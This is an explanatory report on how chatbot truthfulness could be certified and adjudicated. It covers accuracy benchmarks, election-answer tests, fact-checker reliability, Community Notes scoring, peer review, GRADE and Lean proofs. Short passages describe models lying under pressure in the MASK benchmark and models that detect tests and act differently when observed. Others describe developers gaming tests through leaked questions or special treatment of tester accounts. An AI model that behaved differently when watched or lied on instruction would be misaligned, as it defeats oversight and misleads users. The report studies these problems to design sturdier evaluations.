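AI researchers mostly measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can use to compare models. One of the best known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. Haas and colleagues at Google found that almost a third of the questions asked for a date, and 119 asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, unclear questions and ones that every leading model they tried could answer. They also dropped 809 questions because the websites with the answers restrict how AI companies use their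 content. That respects publishers' wishes, but it might also remove subjects on which models are weak.

The top score on the new set, SimpleQA Verified, was 55.6 out of 100, by Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. It is a poor basis for a certificate because it can favor a system that states more falsehoods. The bold system described earlier, which answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, would score 90, while the cautious one, which answers 50 and gets one wrong, would score about 65.

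*AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives more weight to wrong answers. Its main index subtracts points for errors but not for declining to answer, and only three leading models scored above zero at launch. Accuracy alone would not show that Grok 4 was more reliable than GPT-5, because both answered 39% of the questions correctly. But among the questions it did not get right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81% of the time, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

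Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are better evidence about how to measure accuracy than about how accurate chatbots are now. They are also weak evidence about how well chatbots answer voting questions. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that takes its answers from Wikipedia, test what a model can answer without web search, but a chatbot should look up this year's deadline.

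The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, measures honesty instead of accuracy. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company's reputation, and compare the two answers. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A high score on a factuality benchmark therefore does not guarantee that a model will tell the truth when its instructions favor lying, and a certifier should include some questions that apply this kind of pressure.

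### Tests of news and election answers

Field tests, which put realistic questions to the products people use, come closer to what a certifier needs. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with prompts based on known false claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May 2026 test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and other news subjects.

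| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News | At least one significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| States United, early 2026 | Common voter questions | A factual error | 0% |
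| ISD, June 2026 | Ordinary voter questions in English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

Much of the spread probably comes from which questions are asked and what counts as a failure. In the EBU and BBC study, only 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy. Forum AI's failure rate for election answers rises from nearly 36% to 90% if it includes bias and poor choice of sources.

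A rising rate of false claims can also overstate how much chatbots have worsened. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that NewsGuard's rate almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35% in August 2025. Over that year, the share of prompts that chatbots refused to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the share with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase.

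A failure rate also needs a comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said that a teacher would be delighted if three-quarters of a class did the same with a search engine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which older models improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did, though other research suggests that people learn less deeply from AI summaries. These comparisons matter to a government deciding whether to discourage chatbot use, but they matter less to a certifier, because a voter who misses a deadline due to a chatbot's error is harmed even if a search engine would have been wrong too.

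### The test of seven chatbots

Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest of the voting tests from a firm called Dewey Digital. By late October 2026 the test had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search products. The questions concerned 63 close races for Congress and state governor, and covered candidates, their policies and voting rules. From September the researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

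The 13.9% figure comes from a sample of October answers about voting logistics, so the huge total does not make it more precise. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, also reports that 5.9% of the answers in this sample could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. That is fewer than half of the wrong or outdated answers, so a standard that counted only these errors would look much easier to meet.

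Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three of its answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

As NPR reported in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive in the developer interface, and the nonprofit replied that its web results were comparable. Microsoft did not contest the finding about Copilot in the same way and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

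Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, but if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. The two sides could settle the matter with a small test. If the web version were wrong 10% of the time and the developer interface a third of the time, a tester who put about 50 questions to each would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A certifier that uses a developer interface should publish such a comparison with its results, so that it does not have to argue about the point after a company has failed.

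The project also shows the value of testing continuously. On 20 October, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) describes how researchers then searched the answers they had already stored. They found Wedgewood's numbers in 869 answers, on 83 of the 85 days they had data for. Copilot had repeated them 298 times and Gemini only 13.

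In September, a certifier would probably have marked the answers correct, because The New York Times and polling aggregators that the chatbots cited had accepted the numbers. Under the rule against negligent falsehoods, a chatbot that relied on those sources might have a good defence up to the day of the admission, but not for long afterwards. Because the researchers had kept the answers, they could measure the damage after the admission and keep checking how quickly each company corrected its product.

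### How a system can pass the test and still mislead users

Leaked questions are the simplest problem. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so they can end up in training data even if nobody intends to cheat. A certifier can check for this by giving a chatbot both published questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If the chatbot does much better on the published ones, it has probably learned the answers.

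A developer can also pass by luck if it applies often enough. A chatbot at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. With new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

After release, a company may change its model, its search tool or its hidden instructions at any time, and voters then use a different chatbot from the one the certifier tested. Retesting after each update deals with this, but it gives a good chatbot more chances to fail. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% passes the 1,940-answer test 82% of the time, so it would have about a 9% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row. Under a fairer rule, the certifier would need strong evidence of accuracy to issue a certificate and strong evidence of a breach to withdraw it. While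 a certificate is in force, the certifier can combine several months' results to see whether the chatbot is getting worse.

Some models suspect that they are being tested, which can make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that oversight is getting more difficult in several ways. A certifier can reduce the risk of misleading test results by using questions that look like ordinary ones. It can also ask the same question in the style of an exam and in the style of a worried voter, and compare the answers.

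### Buying the sample in a shop

Laboratories that test consumer products have long faced the risk that a company will prepare a special sample. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, avoids this by buying its test products from ordinary shops without telling the manufacturers. An AI tester could do the same by opening an ordinary account, paying for a subscription if necessary, and asking questions without announcing a test.

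Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

Anonymous buying works less well for chatbots than for kettles. A manufacturer cannot alter a kettle after a laboratory has bought it, but an AI company runs its chatbot on its own computers and sees every question. If the company recognises a tester's account, for instance because 300 questions about election law arrive in a burst, it could give that account better answers. To make recognition less likely, testers can spread their questions over many accounts and several weeks. They may also need legal permission, because companies' terms of use can forbid automated questioning.

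Before release, a certifier cannot buy the product and has to test the copy that the developer supplies. It can save the answers and, in the first weeks after release, repeat a random part of the test on the public version, using ordinary accounts. It should
add enough new questions to show whether the developer has fixed only the answers to the old ones. If the public version does clearly worse, the certifier has grounds to suspend the certificate while it finds out why.

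## Ruling on disputed statements: fact-checkers, crowds and tribunals

A test can show that 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but someone who has received a bad answer wants a ruling on that answer. An adjudicator needs a procedure that both sides will accept and a way to tell whether a single statement was a negligent falsehood. Fact-checkers and volunteers on social media already judge disputed claims, mostly ones made by people.

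### The test for a negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues propose that the adjudicator ask whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false and whether AI systems at the time could have recognised this.

Their example is an AI system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light. The hats block only UVB, but most of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground is UVA. A laboratory can show that the claim is false. To find out whether the claim was negligent, the adjudicator puts other sales systems in the same position and asks them about the hats. If almost all of them give a much more accurate answer, or reply "I don't know", the seller's system was negligent. The capability of the seller's system doesn't matter, because otherwise a company could escape blame by using a weak one.

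What the system could have known matters. If the company had a laboratory report on the hats and should have given it to the system, Evans and colleagues would probably hold the company responsible as if the system had known its contents.

The comparison does not work if every hat seller's system exaggerates, or if only one such system exists. The adjudicator could build an honest sales system for comparison, but doing this for every market would be expensive. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest using scores instead. Human evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems, trained to predict such evaluators' ratings, each rate the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.05. If the benchmark systems give it 0.1, it is negligent. If they give it 0.6, the claim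 is still false, but there is no penalty because AI systems of the day could not have recognised this. The standard tightens automatically as the benchmark systems improve.

When a claim is vague, Evans and colleagues would weight the accuracy of each reading by how likely listeners are to adopt it. Suppose the system had said only that the hats "protect you from ultraviolet light". If 70% of listeners would take this to mean nearly all ultraviolet light (accuracy 0.05) and 30% would take it to mean some (accuracy 1), the combined score is 0.335 and the claim passes. If 75% would adopt the stronger reading, the score is about 0.29 and the claim fails. Companies would have good reason to dispute that five-point difference, so the adjudicator might need to survey real customers.

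The adjudicator also needs at least as much expertise in the subject as the system has. Otherwise it must either reject claims it cannot verify, which deprives users of the true ones, or accept them, which lets the system lie. In 2021 Evans and colleagues did not yet consider this a problem, because a group of experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. For subjects where that is no longer true, they suggest using trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones.

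### Hedged claims

Evans and colleagues would have the adjudicator penalise overconfidence on unsettled questions, such as the effect of minimum wages, but permit hedged claims even on questions that seem settled. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would allow this because adjudicators can be wrong too, and people correct a mistaken consensus by exploring alternatives.

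A statement that gives a probability can still be overconfident. A system that says it has considered all the evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist expresses great confidence in its estimate. An adjudicator could call that negligent regardless of whether the figure should be higher or lower.

Companies might attach caveats to everything, much as they publish long terms of service that almost nobody reads. Evans and colleagues reply that users see terms of service once but would see caveats constantly and find them very irritating, so developers would have a commercial reason to leave out needless ones. Users might also trust a system more if it hedged rarely, because unhedged claims have to meet a stricter test.

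This reply is plausible when companies compete for users and penalties are small. But if a fine would cost more than annoying some customers, a company will hedge anyway. A standard could counter this by setting a minimum for useful answers and not counting heavily hedged ones. Hedging may also fail to protect people from a very persuasive system, so Evans and colleagues would consider requiring a system to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with that view.

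### Who accredits the fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, accredits fact-checking organisations but publishes no fact-checks of its own. Its code of principles, which dates from 2016, commits signatories to nonpartisanship and to openness about their sources, methods, funding and corrections. *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) describes a revised code with 31 criteria. An applicant must have published an average of at least one fact-check a week for six months, and no state, party or politician may control its output. It must choose claims mainly for their reach and importance. Because parties rarely make equal numbers of checkable claims, it does not have to check every party equally often.

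An outside assessor, such as a journalism professor or media consultant, reviews each application. According to IFCN's *The advisory board and our pool of assessors*, the assessor receives $350, of which $200 comes from the applicant's fee. IFCN makes the payment, so applicants do not hire their own assessors. The advisory board then votes, and approval requires six votes. Sixteen of the 20 board members come from signatory organisations, and the independent members cannot vote on applications, so fact-checkers decide who else may join. They know the work well, but they may be lenient with colleagues or hard on rivals.

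The assessors' politics can also become an issue. The Dispatch's *Is a Trump Critic ‘In Charge’* describes a dispute over an assessor who had declared support for Hillary Clinton. Sky News corrected its story to make clear that the board grants the status after assessors make recommendations. IFCN had published the assessor's comments on each application, so readers could judge her work. IFCN's European counterpart, the EFCSN, also publishes its assessments. One in its *Verified Members* (2025) shows that an assessor asked the Armenian outlet CivilNet for more information on one criterion before both assessors rated it compliant.

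To keep its status from expiring, a signatory must reapply and meet basically the same requirements as a newcomer. In 2020 IFCN accepted 81 applications, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15. IFCN can investigate a signatory between renewals, but it opened no official investigation that year. When people questioned whether StopFake, a Ukrainian signatory, was nonpartisan, IFCN asked it to reapply early and then approved it.

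The public can also complain to IFCN, but this had little effect in 2020. Orsek and Ozsoy counted 167 complaints from April that year, and IFCN considered 14 of them legitimate. A single source sent a large share of the 167, all against one signatory. Most complainants objected to individual fact-checks on Facebook, and IFCN leaves those disputes to the platforms. Its accreditation therefore shows that a fact-checker follows a sound process, but gives nobody a way to overturn a wrong verdict.

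### Whether fact-checkers agree

If two competent fact-checkers often reach different verdicts on the same claim, a fine should not depend on either verdict. The research seems to conflict on how often this happens. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle, such as those PolitiFact would call "Half True" or "Mostly False". *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, which specialises in online rumours, and found only one real contradiction in 749 matching claims.

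The raw results are probably closer than this suggests. In a 2017 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. This statistic is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement on 30% of statements, a kappa of 0.52 means that the fact-checkers agreed on about 66%. Lee and colleagues found identical ratings for 69.6% of their claims, so the main difference lies in how they treated the other 228:

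| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "Satire" and "Scam" | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but a key detail differed | 57 |
| Snopes checked before there was enough evidence | 13 |
| A real contradiction | 1 |

Some of these ratings differ only because the fact-checkers were rating differently worded claims. Snopes rated it true that five people died during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and PolitiFact rated it false that only one did. Without the 57 pairs of this kind, the share of identical ratings rises to 75%. Differences of focus are harder to dismiss. Both fact-checkers knew that the salaries of members of Congress had not risen by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim "False" and PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because office budgets had gone up. The difference between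 those two ratings would matter to a company facing a penalty.

The choice of claims also affects how often fact-checkers agree. Lim studied presidential candidates, who often speak ambiguously, while Lee and colleagues included every subject. Most fact-checks end in a verdict of false or mostly false, so two fact-checkers will often agree by chance, and a raw percentage of agreement does not correct for that. Fact-checkers also read each other's work, so their verdicts are not fully independent. For example, PolitiFact cited Snopes when it checked a rumour about the rapper DMX three days after Snopes did.

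*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) helps to reconcile the two studies. It compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of how deceptive Donald Trump's statements as president were, and found only a moderate correlation of 0.45. But only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. The database contained no statements that the Post considered true, so the comparison could not show whether PolitiFact had rated any such statements false.

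Fact-checkers therefore seem fairly reliable on whether a clear claim is false, but much less reliable on how false it is. This is a problem for formulas like the microlie count, which raises falsity to the fourth power. If one assessor rates a claim's falsity at 0.5 and another at 0.75, the second rating gives a penalty about five times as large. An adjudicator would do better to rule only on whether a statement violates the standard, and to have two assessors decide independently.

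Choosing what to check also gives fact-checkers power, even when all their verdicts are right. Lee and colleagues note in an appendix that Lim's sample contained 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact but only 325 from the Post, so the overlap could never have been large. During Trump's presidency the Post tried to record every false claim, and its database included 77% of the relevant statements from PolitiFact. An adjudicator that picked its own cases could examine one company far more closely than its competitors.

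### What happened when Meta left

For years Meta paid fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) describes its accreditation as necessary but not sufficient for joining the programme, so its code helped determine who could earn this money. Meta decided what happened to a post after a verdict, and whether the programme continued. Early in 2025 it ended the programme in the United States and switched to crowd-written notes.

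Several American fact-checking outlets had to close as a result, according to a November 2025 IFCN newsletter. Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014, counted 61 American projects at the end of 2025, down from 65 a year earlier. Most other regions also lost a handful of projects, so Meta's American decision was not the only cause. The count does not show how many of the remaining projects cut staff or published less.

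Replacing the money is difficult. PolitiFact (2026) reported on a study of 20 fact-checking organisations in which only two or three survived on donations alone, and two of those were developing products to sell. In January 2026, IFCN announced grants worth $750,000 for the whole field (Holan, 2026, *Let's talk (again) about why fact-checking works*).

An adjudicator that depended on one AI company would be in the same position. The company could end the arrangement whenever the rulings became inconvenient, without having to interfere in any of them. The adjudicator would know this even if the company never did so.

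### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta has modelled its own programme on this one. *Birdwatch*, a 2022 paper that takes its title from the programme's original name, explains how the scoring works. For each rater u and note n, a program predicts the rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful (*Birdwatch* (2022)):

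r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and iᵤ reflects how lenient the rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, which measures how helpful raters find the note after the program adjusts for leniency and viewpoint. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the program infers viewpoints from how people vote. Nobody labels raters as liberal or conservative.

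X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40. At −0.08 or below, the note's status is "not helpful", and anything in between "needs more ratings". To see why one-sided support fails, suppose that μ is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and there are two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Before any adjustment for small samples, the program would score three notes as follows:

| Helpful ratings in camp A | Helpful ratings in camp B | Viewpoint fₙ | Score iₙ | Result |
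|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | Hidden |
| 100% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| 100% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | Published |

The program also penalises large values so that a few votes do not shift its estimates too far. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so the program attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can.

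This caution delays notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every new note about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's score would eventually settle at 0.5, its score after k ratings is roughly 0.5 × k ÷ (k + 9), which reaches 0.40 only after 36 ratings. A note that would settle at 0.6 needs 18, and one that would settle at 0.45 needs 72. Meanwhile the false post keeps spreading, and a note on an obscure post, or in a language with few raters, may never get enough ratings. X has let AI programs write notes since 2025, but people still rate them. If the number of raters stays the same, the extra notes could mean a longer wait for each.

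*Community Notes* (2025) cites research suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains. But the score measures agreement between camps, not truth, so a correct note stays hidden if one camp dislikes it, and a false one could appear if both camps believed it. The program also accounts for only one dimension of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, or mistaking random patterns in the votes for real ones. Two raters who disagree about national politics might share a prejudice about another country, and the program would count their agreement in favour of a note that reflects it.

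X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, so outsiders can recalculate the scores, which is one clear advantage over most fact-checkers. The system would be hard to copy directly for chatbots, because thousands of people may see a post on X, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. An adjudicator could still borrow its principle for politically sensitive cases by requiring a ruling against a company to win support from jurors who usually disagree with each other.

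### Wikipedia and prediction markets

Evans and colleagues also mention Wikipedia and prediction markets as models. Wikipedia's editors settle disputes mainly by checking what reliable published sources report, and they may not add their own research. This lets a large group with varied expertise update articles quickly, but the articles repeat their sources' mistakes. The New York Times accepted Wedgewood's invented polls, so a rule like this would probably have allowed them too.

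In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will turn out to be true, and the price estimates its probability. A record of past prices would help an adjudicator judge how likely a statement seemed on the day a chatbot made it. Evans and colleagues imagine a subsidised market that both AI systems and adjudicators treat as a trusted source. But somebody still has to decide who won each bet. If people bet on what a laboratory will find when it tests a hat, somebody has to run the test. If they bet on a disputed claim about minimum wages, there may never be a result that they all accept.

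### A procedure for an AI adjudicator

If a customer gets sunburnt while wearing one of the hats and complains about the sales system, they should not have to prove that the claim caused the burn, because the standard covers the statement and not its effects. Consumer groups and competing hat sellers should also be allowed to complain, since they are more likely to know that the claim is false. IFCN's experience suggests treating many complaints about one statement as a single case, so that a campaign cannot overwhelm the adjudicator. The adjudicator should also examine a random sample of answers, with users' consent, because some falsehoods will go unreported.

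The adjudicator also needs a reliable record of what the system said. The company should keep the exact words, the date, the earlier conversation, the model version, its hidden instructions and any web pages it used. Without the earlier conversation, the adjudicator could not tell whether the customer had asked for a joke or a short story. The customer needs a copy too, ideally with the company's digital signature to prove that nobody has altered it. Because developers replace their models often, the adjudicator should put the same question to comparable systems within days or arrange for developers to keep old versions running.

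Evans and colleagues suggest that an adjudicator start with cheap software that predicts how a thorough investigation would end, and investigate further when the prediction is uncertain or when someone will pay the full cost. The rare cases that reach the final stage could go to a panel of experts, or to a jury of ordinary people with enough time to learn about the subject. The adjudicator should also send a random sample of the software's confident predictions to the final stage, because it would not otherwise find out when they are wrong.

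The company can then reply. It might show that the laboratory had misled it, or that customers understood the claim differently. In at least some cases, Evans and colleagues want the adjudicator to explain in detail how it reached its decision and publish as much of the exchange as possible. The published reasons should separately explain how the adjudicator interpreted the statement, why it considered the statement false and how comparable systems answered, so that a company can challenge one step without reopening the whole case. Different people should hear an appeal, and a further appeal could go to the courts, which already rule on some false statements by chatbots.

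Evans and colleagues would mark many rulings as provisional and keep re-evaluating them, even if nobody makes the same claim again. Otherwise one mistaken ruling could stop every AI system from repeating something true. New evidence should not make a company negligent in hindsight. But if the company has paid a fine for a statement that turns out to be true, the adjudicator should return the money where it can.

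## What scientific review can certify, and what it misses

An adjudicator who doubts a claim about a hat can send the hat to a laboratory. For most medical and scientific claims, the adjudicator will have to rely on research that other people have already reviewed. "Scientific review" covers four procedures, which certify different things:

- In peer review, a few specialists read a manuscript and advise a journal's editor. Publication certifies that the editor, after hearing them, thought the work sound enough to print.
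- In a systematic review, researchers look for every study of a question and combine the results by a method they fixed in advance. It certifies how strong the evidence was on the day they searched.
- An expert panel issues a joint statement, often before there are many studies to review. It certifies what well-informed people believe at the time.
- After publication, other scientists may repeat a study, and a journal may retract a paper that turns out to be unreliable. A successful replication certifies that the result was not a fluke, while a retraction tells readers to stop relying on the paper.

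### How many errors peer reviewers find

Researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts, as a certifier can plant false answers to test a grader. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Reviewers did no better when the journal hid the authors' names or required signed reports.

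Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 BMJ reviewers examined each paper, and that the average reviewer found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

These counts may understate what reviewers notice. One reviewer of the paper with eight errors later told Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, advised that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more. Reviewers may stop early because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. But in the larger experiment, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping early explains only part of the result. Reviewers also miss errors that experimenters did not plant. *Four Proposals to Help Improve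 the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they caught a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Training peer reviewers helped a little. According to ASAPbio, which promotes open publishing in biology, reviewers who had taken a short course found more major errors than a control group, but the difference had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. Results varied enough between the trials that a modest benefit remains possible.

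Adding reviewers should help more. If each has a 29% chance of finding a given major error, at least one of three reviewers working independently would find it 64% of the time, and it would take nine to reach 95%. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the real gain would be smaller.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper deserves publication. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies and found an average kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.52 for the two fact-checkers that Lim studied. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58% of papers. Some of this disagreement is useful, because editors often choose reviewers with different expertise. Even so, a chatbot should not treat publication in a journal as proof that a claim is true.

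### How long correction takes

Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted papers and found that they were retracted 33 months after publication on average. That average leaves out unreliable papers that no journal has retracted yet. The Lancet took twelve years to retract the 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism.

Most papers that fail to hold up are never retracted. When the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Journals rarely retract a paper solely because a replication failed, and a failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, since the second study may have differed in an important way.

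A standard for AI could make some use of this slow process. Retraction notices are public, so a system with web search could check for one before it cites a paper. As with Wedgewood's invented polls, a system would have little defence for repeating a retracted finding long after the notice. It might have no defence even before the notice if other scientists had already published strong evidence against the finding.

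### Rating certainty instead of truth

Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes systematic reviews of health care. Its reviewers do not declare a treatment effective or ineffective. They estimate its effect on each outcome, such as deaths or days of illness, and rate their certainty in that estimate with a system called GRADE. GRADE's developers also suggest wording to match each rating:

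| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely to be close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect could well be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

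Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict one another, cover different patients or treatments from the ones in question, or contain too little data, or if studies with less favourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large.

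Suppose five randomised trials suggest that a supplement shortens colds by a day. The certainty rating starts at high. The reviewers lower it one level because the participants knew whether they were taking the supplement, and another because the trials are so small that the true effect could be zero. The rating is now low, so the reviewers would write that the supplement may shorten colds by about a day.

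A standard for AI answers could borrow the link between rating and wording. A chatbot that said flatly that the supplement shortens colds would be overclaiming, even if later trials confirmed the claim. The adjudicator would only have to compare the chatbot's wording with the published rating, without deciding whether the supplement works. The same comparison would catch needless hedges, such as "may" where the rating is high.

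GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A chatbot could do the same by telling a patient how certain the evidence is and letting them decide whether a day's relief is worth it.

The ratings still depend on judgement, and two teams can differ over whether a flaw should lower a rating by one level or two. The ratings are also not probabilities, so a certifier cannot count how often "probably" turned out to be right unless someone first attaches numbers to the words. High certainty is also rare. Fleming and colleagues (2016) examined 608 Cochrane reviews, and only about one in seven had high-certainty evidence for the first-listed main outcome. Most honest medical answers would therefore include hedges, and users may stop noticing them.

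The larger obstacle is time. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that systematic reviews of medical treatments took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Also, GRADE suits questions about what a treatment or policy does, and is of no use for checking a voting deadline.

### When the system knows more than its judges

All these procedures assume that reviewers know roughly as much as the author. Evans and colleagues compare the future judges of AI to a hunter-gatherer who has to decide whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. The hunter-gatherer cannot tell whether an answer is correct and lacks the background to follow the evidence for it.

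The difficulty is smaller when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A prediction about next month's laboratory result is also easy to check, if the judge can wait. A claim that some policy will save lives over 20 years can't be checked so easily.

For claims like that, human judges would need the AI assistance that Evans and colleagues propose. In one version, called debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the false one 10% of the time. If the opposing system points to the false step, the judge only has to check that one. Debate fails if the judge cannot understand that step, or if both systems share the same misconception.

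Evans and colleagues also mention building AI systems transparent enough for something like a lie detector. That would test honesty, not truthfulness.

Planted errors could show whether an AI assistant helps judges find flaws in arguments. The organisers would give arguments with known flaws to two groups of judges, one with the assistant and one without, and count how many flaws each group found. The flaws would have to be subtle enough to resemble the mistakes of a system that knows more than the judges, and people would find it hard to create them without help from such a system.

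### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person could read. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it then took about 20 years of human labour to produce a formal proof, with every step written out so that a computer can check it. AI has removed most of that labour. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

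Anthropic wrote that proof in Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by the rules of logic. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

The kernel does not check that the formal statement means what the accompanying paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, but these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the resulting statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it because it is false.

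The more dangerous mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. If the writer accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two that did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

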